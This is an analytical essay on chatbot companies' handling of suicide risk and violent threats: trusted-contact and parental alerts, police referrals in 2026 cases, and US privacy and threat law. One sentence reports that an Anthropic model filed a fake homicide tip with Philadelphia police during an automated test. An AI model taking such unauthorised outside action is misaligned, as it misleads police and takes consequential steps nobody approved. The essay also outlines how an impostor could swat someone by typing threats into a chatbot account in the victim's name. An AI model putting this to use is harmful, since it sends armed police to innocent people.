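Adults have had a similar option since May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

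1. The user names one adult, such as a friend or relative, in the settings. That person has a week to accept.
2. If software later detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests how to begin.
3. A small team of trained people reviews the situation, which OpenAI tries to do in under an hour.
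4. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact gets an email, a text message or a notification in the app. It says that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in, without quoting or attaching the chat.

The user has agreed to all this in advance, which answers most of the privacy objection. The warning in the second step also gives the user a chance to speak to the friend before OpenAI does. But the warning comes when a suicidal person may not want anyone to know, and users can remove their contact at any time. OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement what happens if someone does that during the review.

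A one-hour target for review is fast for a company with so many users, but it may be too slow for someone in immediate danger. After the review, the contact still has to notice the message, which could take until morning.

When NPR (2026) tried the feature in September, a reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen it mentioned. A colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it. When asked about it directly, ChatGPT first suggested that the user might be thinking of another app. The feature didn't work in voice conversations. OpenAI said that adoption was good but gave no number. It also said that ChatGPT may suggest the feature to people who seem to be in distress.

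Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the contact feature to everyone before an emergency. In focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, people who had survived suicide attempts or struggled with suicidal thoughts wanted to be able to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide-prevention clinic, was more doubtful. She said people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others, so those who have never told anyone may not respond to a chatbot's suggestion.

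### Meta's lower threshold

Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (July 2026) describes a dedicated AI system that looks for clear references to self-harm, including subtle ones, in teenagers' chats with Meta AI. Staff review every flagged chat before Meta sends an alert. If they can't tell what the teenager meant, they alert the parent anyway. The alerts go to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, at first in the US, UK, Australia and Canada.

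Meta admits that its low threshold for alerting parents will sometimes worry them for no reason. This is easier to defend than a low threshold for calling the police, because a false alarm to parents usually means only a frightening evening and an awkward conversation for the family. That reasoning doesn't hold when a teenager is in trouble partly because of their parents.

Meta also plans to contact emergency services when a chat suggests that a user, adult or teenager, is at imminent risk of suicide, which OpenAI said it would not do. Meta was building a way to do this in July. It already does so for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide in the previous year. Extending the practice to Meta AI would cover conversations that have no human audience, unlike Facebook posts, which users choose to let other people see.

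### How many visits this could mean

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that this was 1.2 million people a week, based on 800 million users. With a billion users, it would be 1.5 million. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer estimate, and NPR was still using the October 2025 data eleven months later.

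The estimate could be too high or too low. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to measure because they are rare, and that to catch a useful share of them, its software has to flag some harmless conversations. The 0.15% figure also covers only explicit signs, so it leaves out people who only hint at suicide.

OpenAI would not send the police to everyone in this group even if it dropped the exclusion, since most would not be in imminent danger. The table shows what would happen if its reviewers judged various assumed shares of the 1.5 million to be at imminent risk.

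| Share judged to be at imminent risk | Police visits per week | Police visits per year | Compared with Meta's 19,000 referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150,000 | 7.8 million | 410 times |
| 1% | 15,000 | 780,000 | 41 times |
| 0.1% | 1,500 | 78,000 | 4 times |

Even the figure in the bottom row is nearly 100 times OpenAI's current rate of about 800 referrals a year. The visits would be spread over many countries, and some people would get several. Reviewers would have to read the chats before any visit. At five minutes each, reading 1.5 million chats a week would take more than 3,000 full-time reviewers.

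Most of the people police visited would not have been about to die. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. If the 15,000 people in the middle row resembled his high-risk group, between 450 and 600 of them would die by suicide within about two years. About five of those deaths would occur in the week of the visit if they were spread evenly over time. The real number would probably be higher, because someone who describes a plan for tonight is in more danger than the average high-risk patient. Even so, police would visit a great many people for each death they could prevent that week.

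The same numbers are also the best reason to consider visits. If intervening at the right moment saved even a small fraction of those 450 to 600 people, it would save far more lives than OpenAI's referrals for violence plausibly could.

### What a visit might do

It is much less clear whether visits save many lives. Meta's figure counts referrals, not their outcomes, so it can't show how many of the 19,000 people were in danger or how many were worse off afterward.

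Saltz and Leibowicz report concerns about "active rescue", meaning emergency intervention that can be against a person's will. Mental-health experts and people with experience of suicidal crises told them that it is often fraught, especially for members of minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence. It can also end in involuntary hospitalization. These dangers are real, but the consultations can't show how often a rescue goes wrong or saves someone.

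Fear of forced intervention can also stop people from seeking help. Saltz and Leibowicz write that many people keep quiet about suicidal thoughts to avoid involuntary hospitalization, and that some avoid helplines for the same reason. By some counts, more than half of people with mental-health conditions never seek treatment, though cost, stigma and waiting lists also contribute to that. If ChatGPT users came to expect a police visit, an unknown number would presumably stop telling it about suicidal thoughts, and it could no longer encourage them to call a hotline or a friend.

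NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who, before her death, confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Nobody else could have sought help for her, which is a reason for the company to act. But she hid these thoughts from her therapist, who might have intervened, and she might have hidden them from ChatGPT as well if she had expected it to intervene.

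Reviewers would also have poor information. Past suicide attempts and self-harm are the strongest predictors of suicide, but a chatbot company usually has no access to that history. A person can also move toward a crisis and back out of it within one conversation. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* says that any assessment is a weak predictor of what people will do, and that some users don't want to be handed off to a human.

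### The flagged messages in the Raine case

Adam Raine's parents allege in their lawsuit that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* reports that his mother, Maria Raine, told NBC News that the chatbot knew her son was suicidal and had a plan, yet did nothing. An amended complaint, summarized by Platformer, alleges that OpenAI had instructed the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when users discussed self-harm.

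If the figure is right, the software repeatedly detected the danger, and the failure came afterward. This fits OpenAI's August 2025 post, which described human review for users planning to harm others but not for users planning to harm themselves, who got a reply from the model and a crisis line number. A flag on one of Raine's messages may therefore never have reached anyone who could act on it.

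Hundreds of flags on one account are much stronger evidence of risk than one ambiguous sentence. A reviewer would have had good reason to open the account, even if some of the 377 flagged messages were false positives or mild remarks.

Raine was 16, and his parents were more obvious people to tell than the police. They could have stayed with him, taken him to a doctor and kept helping him for months. OpenAI didn't offer notices to parents until about five months after his death, and even today his parents would hear nothing unless their accounts were linked to his. The case is a strong argument for parental notices and a weaker one for police referrals, since OpenAI could have contacted the police only if it couldn't reach the family.

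### Whether privacy justifies two rules

Privacy alone can't justify treating suicidal users differently from users who threaten others. Users describe suicide and murder in the same kind of chat, and OpenAI's scanning software and safety summaries cover both. Altman's list of risks serious enough for human review starts with "threats to someone's life" and lists "plans to harm others" separately. By the time OpenAI decides whether to call the police, it has already intruded on both users' privacy to much the same extent.

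One possible reason to treat threats against others differently from suicide risk is that a potential victim hasn't agreed to the risk and may not know she needs to protect herself, whereas a suicidal user is risking his own life. But many people in an acute crisis are in no state to make a settled choice, and a crisis can pass. Saltz and Leibowicz note that clinicians have a duty to break confidentiality when a patient is in imminent danger. Respect for the user's choice can support a higher threshold for intervening, but it hardly supports a complete ban.

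A better argument compares a police referral with the company's other options. Police can warn a potential victim or take away an attacker's gun, and OpenAI has no gentler measure that protects the victim as well. Telling the attacker's best friend might help but isn't reliable. For a suicidal user, a friend, parent or counselor can do much of what an officer could, with less risk of making things worse. (If the user also threatens someone else, the rule for threats to others applies.) On this view, privacy matters because a company shouldn't expose someone's most private thoughts to the police when a less intrusive step would probably work at least as well.

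This argument depends on the less intrusive step being available. It fails for an adult who has named no trusted contact for the company to alert, ignores the hotline number and writes that a suicide attempt is already under way. Reviewers hardly need to predict anything in that case, but OpenAI's 2025 wording still rules out a police referral. An exception for attempts in progress would add far fewer police visits than a general rule, and the company could ask for an ambulance where local services allow it. Some users would still hide an attempt for fear of being stopped, but they would lose less by hiding it than people who are in no immediate danger and need to talk about suicidal thoughts would lose by staying silent.

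Treating teenagers and adults differently is also hard to defend in such a case. Altman was willing to contact the authorities about a 17-year-old in imminent danger if the parents couldn't be reached. Once ChatGPT registers that the same user has turned 18, it unlinks the parent's account and the parent stops receiving notices. After that, OpenAI has not promised to notify anyone unless the user has set up a trusted contact.

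## Handing a conversation to the police and what follows

After reviewers decide to refer a user who threatens other people, they must choose which police force to contact, how much of the conversation to send, and which details will help officers find the user. Companies have published little about these choices, so most of what outsiders know comes from a few police investigations.

### Four cases from 2026

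| Case | What the user wrote | Route to the police | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Palm Beach County, Florida | Plans, over about two months, to kill his former girlfriend | OpenAI to the FBI, then the FBI to the county sheriff | Arrest, guilty plea to three felonies, eight years' probation, no formal conviction |
| Claude, San Antonio, Texas | Messages on 11 August about shooting children at a nearby elementary school | The FBI to the police; unclear how the FBI found out | Arrest, felony charge, bail of $250,000 |
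| Claude, San Francisco | A message on 14 August that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and was targeting Anthropic's chief executive | Anthropic to the city police | Account ban; no arrest or charge by 4 September |
| Claude, Lee County, Florida | Messages on 26 and 27 September that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office and had a new gun | Anthropic to law enforcement | Arrest, felony charge, arraignment set for 2 November |

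Only the first case has led to a sentence. The former Goldman Sachs analyst faced up to 25 years in prison. He pleaded guilty on 13 August, but the judge withheld adjudication, so he is on probation without a felony conviction. According to IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'*, the conditions of his probation include two years of electronic monitoring, mental-health treatment, and a ban on guns and on contacting the woman. The judge accepted the plea deal only after the woman agreed to it.

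The San Antonio case may not have been a referral by the chatbot provider. WBAP's *Man Arrested After AI Chats Detail Alleged Plan To ‘Shoot Up Kids’* (2026) reported the 22-year-old man's charge and bail. The police had learned of the chat from the FBI, but according to Clayton's *As generative AI grows, so do concerns about criminal misuse* (2026), it isn't clear how the FBI first heard about the threats. Anthropic or someone who knew the man may have reported him.

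The man in the San Francisco case told the San Francisco Standard, a local news site, that he had been joking. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson, who told the Standard that the case was "our safeguards process working as intended".

The Lee County woman told investigators that she used Claude as a diary and reportedly denied that she meant to attack anyone, according to RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*. Tom's Hardware checked the court records and found a felony charge dated 30 September (*Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*). News outlets do not appear to have reported what happened at the arraignment, so she should be regarded as accused, not convicted.

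In a newer case, a man in his 40s in South Korea who was angry at Claude's answers wrote on 24 November that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and ship the explosives as cargo. Anthropic told the FBI, which told the Korean police. On 2 December, officers searched his apartment near Seoul while a special unit stood by, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc'd To The FBI After A Korean User Threatened To Bomb* (2026). They found no explosives and decided that he posed no danger.

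Anthropic is known to have made three of these five reports, and two of the three concerned threats against Anthropic itself. A company has good reasons to take such threats seriously, and it can warn its own guards at once. But the company deciding whether to report the user is then also the possible victim, and outsiders can't check whether it would have reported the same words about a different company.

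### An excerpt or the whole conversation

Cheon and colleagues want companies to send the police only relevant excerpts and the details needed to identify the people involved, and want the police to use legal process, such as a warrant, to get more. A long chat history can reveal a user's illnesses, debts and affairs that have nothing to do with the threat, and officers can't forget what they have read.

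An excerpt can also mislead. Police who see only "I'll kill her tonight" can't tell that the user was writing dialogue for a play. The company's reviewer has seen the surrounding conversation, so the police depend on the reviewer to include any context that makes the threat more or less credible.

IBTimes UK reported that the records that reached the sheriff in the analyst's case contained his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The deputy who read them saw "rehearsal and planning" instead of emotional outbursts. The analyst's messages were detailed enough that the replies might not have changed this assessment, and detectives could compare them with the woman's screenshots of what he had sent her. In other cases the replies could matter a great deal, because the chatbot might have proposed the violent scene that the user continued, or later talked the user out of the plan.

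The chatbot's replies are also the missing context in the Korean case, since the man said they had made him angry. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI, Prompting Police Visit* (2026), the reports don't specify whether Anthropic sent the FBI those replies or any earlier part of the conversation.

A sensible referral would probably include the threat, the surrounding messages from both the user and the chatbot, and a short note of the reviewer's reasons for and against believing the threat. The company could preserve the rest of the chat history in case a court orders its disclosure. This gives the police slightly more than the minimum, but police who see an excerpt without the chatbot's replies could send officers to the home of someone who was playing a game.

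The company should also distinguish what it knows from what the user claims. An arrest warrant quoted in ABC Color's *Condenan a un hombre en Florida que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato* (2026) describes OpenAI's emergency notice to the FBI about the analyst. OpenAI quoted his threats and warned that he was tracking the woman's schedule and had described a murder-suicide plan. He had also told ChatGPT that he had bought an AR-15-style rifle, a Glock pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said that he owned no firearms. Officers need to hear about such claims before they arrive, but they may approach the user very differently if they know that the guns are unconfirmed.

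### Which police force, and how fast

A company can contact the local police directly if it knows where the user or the target is. This avoids a step, and local officers may already know the person. But the United States has thousands of police agencies, and a company that has never dealt with a small sheriff's office may not know whom to call or whether anyone there will read its message. A national body such as the FBI gives the company a single contact and can find out which local force is responsible. It can also pass a report abroad. (OpenAI has promised Canadian police a direct contact, which would avoid the detour through Washington.)

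Each additional agency that handles a report can delay the response. In the Korean case, the report went from Anthropic to the FBI, then to South Korea's National Police Agency and finally to local officers. Korean police reportedly said that Anthropic had contacted the FBI immediately, but officers reached the apartment eight days after the message. In the OpenAI case, the analyst began writing about his former girlfriend in March, and the FBI gave the records to the sheriff in May. One of his messages set a deadline of "the end of this month". The reports don't give the date of OpenAI's notice, so the delay may have occurred at OpenAI, at the FBI or at both.

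Reports to local police can also come late. The San Francisco man wrote his message on a Friday afternoon, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic notified the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. Anthropic may have spent the weekend assessing the threat and protecting its chief executive in other ways, but the police would have learned of the message too late to prevent an attack on Saturday.

In Lee County, a user's first message came at 5:10 on a Saturday morning and announced an attack "right the now", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *‘I’m Going To Shoot Up The Sheriff’s’*. In a second message about 20 hours later, she wrote that she had a new gun. The first threat had become less credible because no attack had happened, but the new gun made a later attack seem more feasible. She was charged within four days of the first message, which is fast for an investigation but would have been too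 late to prevent the immediate attack she had threatened.

### Finding the right person

An account does not necessarily identify the person using it. It may include a name, an email address, a phone number and payment details, some of which the user could have invented. The company may also have the user's IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. An internet provider can often match that address to a household or business, but several people may share the connection, and a user can hide the address with a service such as a VPN.

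An attacker could use this for a form of swatting, the practice of reporting a fake emergency to send armed police to someone's home. The attacker could open a chatbot account in the victim's name, or take over the victim's account, and type a detailed plan for a school shooting. If the company's software flags the plan and its reviewers find it credible, the company refers the case and the police go to the victim's address. None of the five cases above is reported to have involved an impostor.

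Officers may trust a report from a well-known chatbot company more than an anonymous call, especially if it comes with pages of apparently private writing. An impostor could use that trust to swat someone by sending a chatbot threats in that person's name, although a phone call is quicker and the impostor can't be sure that the company will notice the messages or report them. The company's review doesn't remove this danger, because reviewers judge whether the threat sounds real, and an impostor will try to make it sound real.

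Account history is probably the best defense against impersonation. A reviewer should be suspicious if an account is a few hours old, gives an unusually full name and address, and contains only threats. Signs of a hijacked account are a login from a new device or place, a recent password change and a sudden change in writing style. A paid account with two years of recipes and homework questions is harder to fake, although a roommate could still use the owner's unlocked laptop. The company could send the police these facts along with the name, and state how confident it is that the named person wrote the messages.

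The police can then check the identity independently. In November 2026, somebody emailed Miami-Dade's sheriff threats to bomb a school and kill the sheriff's family. The account was in a man's name and a picture of his driver's license was attached, but an impostor could have used both. CBS News' *Central Florida man accused of emailing threats to Miami-Dade Sheriff Rosie Cordero-Stutz* reports that detectives made an emergency request to Google, whose records linked the account to the man's cellphone and to the internet connection of an extended-stay hotel. Hotel staff confirmed that he was staying there. He has pleaded not guilty.

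Those checks didn't take long. The first email arrived at 3:21 p.m., and agents were at the hotel by 10 p.m. In another Florida case, investigators subpoenaed X and Apple to identify the owner of an account that had threatened the state's governor, and arrested him about two months after the post. They may have had other reasons for the delay, but the comparison suggests that a company can give the police a name without sending every detail it holds at the outset. It can send the threat with basic account details, then answer an emergency request for the rest the same evening.

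An impostor can also pretend to be the company, so a police force that receives an alarming transcript by email should call the company on a number the force already has. Police tip lines can receive convincing false reports even without a malicious sender. Freedom Bunker reports that one of Anthropic's models filed a fake homicide tip with the Philadelphia police during an automated test in July 2026, and that the company told the police 81 days later.

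If the user's identity is still uncertain, officers can visit the person quietly and ask questions before they consider sending a tactical unit. Such a visit is risky if the threat is genuine, so it makes most sense when the message mentions no weapon or immediate target.

### Can a diary entry be a criminal threat?

Under Florida Statute 836.10, anyone who sends or posts a written threat of murder, injury, a mass shooting or terrorism commits a second-degree felony. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* points out, however, that the writer must send the threat in a way that lets another person view it. The Lee County woman wrote to a chatbot, and nobody at the sheriff's office would have seen her words if Anthropic had not reported them.

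A prosecutor could argue that "may be viewed" covers any text another person could see, whether or not the writer wanted it seen. Claude runs on Anthropic's computers, and the company's staff can read flagged chats, as they did in this case. Tom's Hardware suggests that the conversation may qualify on this basis. Anthropic's published policies would also help the prosecution, because they warn users about disclosure to law enforcement and the woman could have known that a human might read her words. Clearer warnings to users, which privacy advocates want for good reasons, would strengthen that argument.

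The defense could reply that this reading makes the requirement nearly meaningless. Employees of an email or storage provider may be able to open a customer's unsent drafts and private journal, so a threat in either could become a felony even if the author never showed it to anyone. Florida's legislature presumably included the phrase to limit the crime to threats that are in some sense communicated to others.

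A court would also have to decide whether the text qualifies when the user writes it or only when a reviewer opens it. If it qualifies only when a reviewer opens it, an element of the crime depends on the company's monitoring. Two people could type the same sentence into two chatbots, and only the one whose provider employs reviewers would have committed a felony. Counting the text when the user writes it avoids that odd result, but covers every threat typed into any service whose staff could read it, including the great majority that no human sees.

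The defense has the better argument about the purpose of such a law, but the prosecution reads it more literally. It is hard to predict which reading a Florida judge would prefer. Cheon and colleagues leave the question open. They note only that some threat laws presuppose another person who receives or could view the threat, and that text written only to an AI needs a separate legal judgment.

Prosecutors charged the analyst under the same statute, but his guilty plea doesn't settle whether it covers threats made only to a chatbot. He had also sent threats directly to his former girlfriend, as Hindustan Times' *Goldman analyst arrested after telling ChatGPT he wanted to murder ex-girlfriend* reported. Those messages plainly reached another person, as did the emails to Miami-Dade's sheriff.

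South Korean police faced a similar problem. The Korea Herald, as cited by Freedom Bunker, reported that they were considering whether they could charge the man, since he had made his threat in a chat and not in a public post. A day after the search, AFP reported in *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (The Straits Times) that the police had closed the case, so a charge now seems unlikely.

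Even a public threat may not lead to a conviction. The man whose X account had threatened Florida's governor admitted that the account was his and called the post "an expression of frustration". Prosecutors dropped all five counts in March 2026. FOX 35 Orlando's *Charges dismissed against man accused of making social media threats* reported the dismissal but did not give their reasons.

### A judge's approval before punishment

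Cheon and colleagues propose that a judge should separately review the case before the state punishes a user for a referred chat itself. They base this on a US law that protects the records of people in addiction treatment. Prosecutors can't use those records against patients without their consent or a court order, because people who expect their records to be used against them may avoid treatment.

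The judge could ask whether the referral was justified, including whether the harm was serious and whether a human had reviewed the case. The judge could also look for conduct beyond the conversation, such as buying a weapon or visiting the target. Prosecutors could still use the chat in the ordinary way as evidence of a different crime. In the analyst's case, they could have used his ChatGPT messages to help prove that he was stalking his former girlfriend. The Lee County charge appears to rest on the chat itself, so it would need the judge's review, and the judge would presumably want to know whether the woman had really bought a gun.

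The proposal addresses a real problem, which is that the same ambiguous threat can be used to justify both a police visit and a felony charge. A company's reviewer may be right to report such a threat, because it is better to check on someone than to miss an attack. That reasoning supports a visit to the person's home, but not a felony charge when the visit shows that the person had no weapon and no plan.

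There are also good arguments against an additional hearing, which might mostly repeat work that courts already do. A court has to decide whether a defendant's words meet the legal definition of a threat, and the defendant can ask a judge to dismiss the charge if they don't. If the problem is that statute 836.10 is unclear, the legislature could more simply state whether it covers text written only to a machine.

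The comparison with addiction treatment is also weak, as Cheon and colleagues partly acknowledge. Treatment records come from a relationship meant to provide care, and the law protects them to encourage people to seek treatment. People use general-purpose chatbots for many things, from asking tax questions to planning crimes, so a rule that protects users who confide in a chatbot will sometimes also protect those planning crimes.

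Making the outcome of a prosecution depend on the quality of the referral could also let guilty people benefit from a company's mistake that had nothing to do with their guilt. If a company reported a man without human review, for example, a judge might block his prosecution even though he meant what he wrote. Courts sometimes exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, but this would do little to deter a company, which loses nothing when the prosecution is blocked.

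Criminal charges can also let authorities protect a victim. The analyst's sentence includes treatment and keeps him away from his former girlfriend and from guns for years, which a police visit ending in a warning can't do. His case wouldn't have needed the proposed extra review, which applies only where prosecutors want to punish the chat alone, because he had stalked and threatened a real person.

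A safeguard that applies only when a judge considers the charge would come too late to prevent much of the harm from a mistaken report. Long before then, police could arrest the user and search her house, and newspapers could print her name. A stricter standard for arrests based only on a chat would protect such a user better, but it would give officers fewer options when they first respond to a report.

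### What the police can do with a report

Officers can act quickly on a report that identifies the writer, the target and the evidence of intent. If the company reports something vaguer, such as that an unidentified user has "expressed violent thoughts", officers may first have to ask it who the user is. They can then look for earlier incidents or registered guns and perhaps visit the user, but they will often lack grounds for a search or an arrest. A vague report is still useful if it fits with something in police files, as it might have in Tumbler Ridge.

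Police may also feel unable to ignore weak reports. The FBI's Houston office has promised to investigate every school threat it finds and to use "all available resources" until it knows whether the threat is real. It received 42 tips about school threats in the last school year. According to FOX 26 Houston's *FBI Houston reports arrests for school threats* (2026), the office warned that hoaxes use up resources and divert agents from actual crises. A chatbot company that refers doubtful cases as a precaution leaves the police to investigate them.

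Other large platforms cite the volume of material as a reason for reporting less. YouTube's head of UK public policy told the Southport Inquiry, the British public inquiry at which OpenAI also testified, that YouTube removes too much hate speech for reporting every piece to be practical. According to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*, the inquiry's barrister asked whether he was "seriously suggesting" that police would feel overwhelmed. YouTube gave no figure for the volume in that testimony, and it has an interest in not having to sort through the material. Its argument also applies only to reporting everything, which leaves open whether it could report the worst cases.

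The US system for reporting child sexual abuse material offers better evidence because companies have had to use it for years. A 2024 Stanford study by Grossman and colleagues, cited by Cheon and colleagues, documented problems with the quality of reports and an overload on the police who receive them. Unlike these reports, referrals about violence don't go through a clearinghouse first, so each police force has to sort them itself.

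OpenAI's child-abuse reports, though, outnumber its referrals by about 300 to one. If each referral took 20 hours of police work (an assumption), the current rate of roughly 800 a year would occupy about eight full-time officers worldwide. The 2,064 suspicious cases a week left after review in the earlier screening example would occupy more than 1,000. At the current rate, OpenAI's referrals can hardly overload the police as a whole, although a few could strain a small sheriff's office. A legal duty to report every worrying chat could create the problems of the child-abuse reporting system within months.

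### Why the known cases don't give an error rate

The cases in the table can't show how often referrals lead to an arrest. Three of the four cases led to one, but one of the four may not be a referral, and the public usually hears about a case because police arrested someone. If a company makes 200 referrals, 20 lead to arrests, and only those 20 reach the news, every publicly known case will involve an arrest, even though 90% of the referrals did not lead to one. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in one quarter of 2026, and only a handful of its cases are public.

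Some cases become public without an arrest, but they aren't typical either. The San Francisco and Korean cases were newsworthy because they involved threats against one of the best-known AI companies. Police records seen by The Wall Street Journal include cases that attracted less attention. In June, for instance, Anthropic's security staff reported an Oklahoma man who wanted a refund and wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*. Anthropic's security team routinely reports threats to police departments around the country, according to The American Prospect, cited by Freedom Bunker. The reports to police may include emails and public posts as well as chats, so they can't be added to the count of referrals.

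Whether police make an arrest doesn't show whether a referral was correct. Police can arrest someone for words alone, and a visit from officers may persuade someone they don't arrest to abandon a plan he never admits to having had.

To estimate how often referrals are wrong, a company would need to record every one and learn from the police whether they found a weapon, signs of preparation, or a teenager's joke, or had been sent to the wrong person's address. Independent researchers could then examine a random sample of referrals and check those cases again after a year. They would still have to guess what some people would have done without a visit, but they could count the searches that turned up nothing and the visits to people who had written no threat.

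## What the law permits and requires

US federal law allows a chatbot company to tell the police that a user seems about to kill someone, but does not require it to. The plaintiffs in 38 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting argue that OpenAI had a duty to tell the police. European Union law already imposes a duty to report threats to life, though it may not cover private chats.

### Permission in an emergency

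In the US, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets out when providers may disclose user conversations to law enforcement. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) explains that section 2702 generally forbids two kinds of provider to disclose the contents of their users' communications: an "electronic communication service", which lets people send or receive messages, and a "remote computing service", which stores or processes data for the public. A company can be both.

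Section 2702(b)(8) makes an exception for emergencies. A provider may give the contents of a communication to a government body if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the emergency requires disclosure without delay. The provider may disclose only communications relating to the emergency. A parallel clause, (c)(4), covers account records such as the user's name.

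The good-faith standard protects a company that honestly mistakes fiction for a real threat. But the "without delay" requirement limits how far the company can lower its threshold. The requirement clearly covers a man who writes that he will stab his neighbor tonight. It fits less well when a user has bought a gun for an attack but set no date, a case that OpenAI's looser criteria may now cover. The company could argue that it can't wait because it doesn't know the date. That seems reasonable for a user who has a weapon and a stated plan, but much less so for someone who has only written angry messages.

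The Act's other exceptions don't help much with threats of violence. A provider may disclose contents that it came across inadvertently and that appear to pertain to a crime, but a company that runs software to look for threats can hardly claim to have found them inadvertently. A provider may also disclose information to protect its own rights or property, which might cover a bomb threat against its headquarters. Cheon and colleagues did not model their criteria on this exception because it protects the provider's interests instead of people's safety. Providers may also disclose information with the user's consent, and a company might claim that users consented by accepting its privacy policy, although few users will have read the policy.

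Christakis (2026) points out in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that these rules were designed for email and messaging. Companies now apply them to chatbot conversations, which are unusually intimate and hard to interpret, and which software assesses before any person does.

### Does the Act cover chatbots?

A chatbot conversation has only one human participant, so it is unclear whether it counts as a communication under a law written for messages between people. Colorado Lawyer wrote in the spring of 2026 that courts would probably protect chats as they protect private messages on social media, but that there was no known reported decision on the question.

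Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Act clearly applies. She cites the surveillance-law experts Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who conclude from the Act's legislative history that a communication doesn't have to involve a second person. She adds that courts have treated data sent between a visitor and a website as electronic communications for over 20 years, even though the visitor is dealing with a computer. Courts have also counted search queries as "contents", and a prompt to ChatGPT resembles a search query.

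A federal agent seemed to share this view when he cited the Act in applying for a warrant for a user's data from OpenAI. Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied the wording from his usual template for email warrants.

On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs with narrow redactions, including for advice on making explosives and other weapons. OpenAI had asked her to keep the logs sealed, partly on the basis of the Stored Communications Act. According to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

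The ruling carries less weight than a decision that the Act does not cover chatbots, because Corley was deciding whether court filings should stay secret and OpenAI had the burden of persuading her. Another judge could reach a different conclusion after fuller argument. Pfefferkorn's position still looks stronger, since the definition of a remote computing service mainly requires storing and processing data for the public, and OpenAI does both.

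If the Act doesn't apply, neither does its ban on disclosure, so companies don't need its emergency exception. They could then send the police a much wider range of chats, subject to their own promises and any other privacy law. They could report urgent threats whether or not the Act applies, so the users who would lose the most protection are those whose chats are alarming but fall short of an emergency.

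### Why Congress can't simply order companies to search

Section 2258A requires providers to report child sexual abuse material they know of, but does not require them to look for it. A law that required them to look could undermine prosecutions.

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government and often requires a warrant. It doesn't restrict a private company acting for its own reasons. If OpenAI scans chats to keep its product safe and then reports a threat, a prosecutor can generally use what it found. But a company that searches on the government's behalf can count as the government's agent, and the Fourth Amendment then applies to its search too.

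The Fourth Amendment may apply to a private company's search even if the government did not order it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the US Supreme Court considered federal rules on drug and alcohol tests for railroad workers. Some of the rules authorized private railroads to test workers but did not require it. The court held that the government had encouraged this testing strongly enough for the Fourth Amendment to apply, although it found the tests reasonable.

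A defendant would also have to show that his chats are protected from government searches. Under the "third-party doctrine", people can lose constitutional protection for information they hand to a company. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes how the Supreme Court limited that doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a case about 127 days of cellphone location records. Best Lawyers argues that chatbot prompts deserve at least the protection that a federal appeals court gave to emails in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), because users also write prompts and entrust them to a provider.

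If Congress required every chatbot company to scan all conversations for planned violence and report what it found, prosecutors might be unable to use some of those reports in court. For example, if a man were charged after a company reported that he had described a plan to attack his workplace, his lawyer could argue that the company searched his private writing on the government's orders, without a warrant or any reason to suspect him. If the judge agreed, prosecutors might lose the chat and perhaps the evidence that police found because of it. The police might still have prevented the attack, but the man could go free.

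Courts have already found this problem elsewhere in the child-abuse reporting system. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had matched one image attached to an email, and an analyst at the national clearinghouse then opened the email and three other attachments. A federal appeals court held that the clearinghouse was a government entity or agent and that opening them was a search. (Courts later admitted the evidence because the investigators had acted in good faith.)

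A law that required companies to report only threats their staff had already found would carry less risk. It would also let each company decide how hard to look for threats.

### Tarasoff and its limits

The best-known American duty to warn arose from a lawsuit that Tatiana Tarasoff's parents brought after her murder. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, had told his clinicians that he intended to kill her. They notified the campus police, who questioned him, found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her, but he later killed her.

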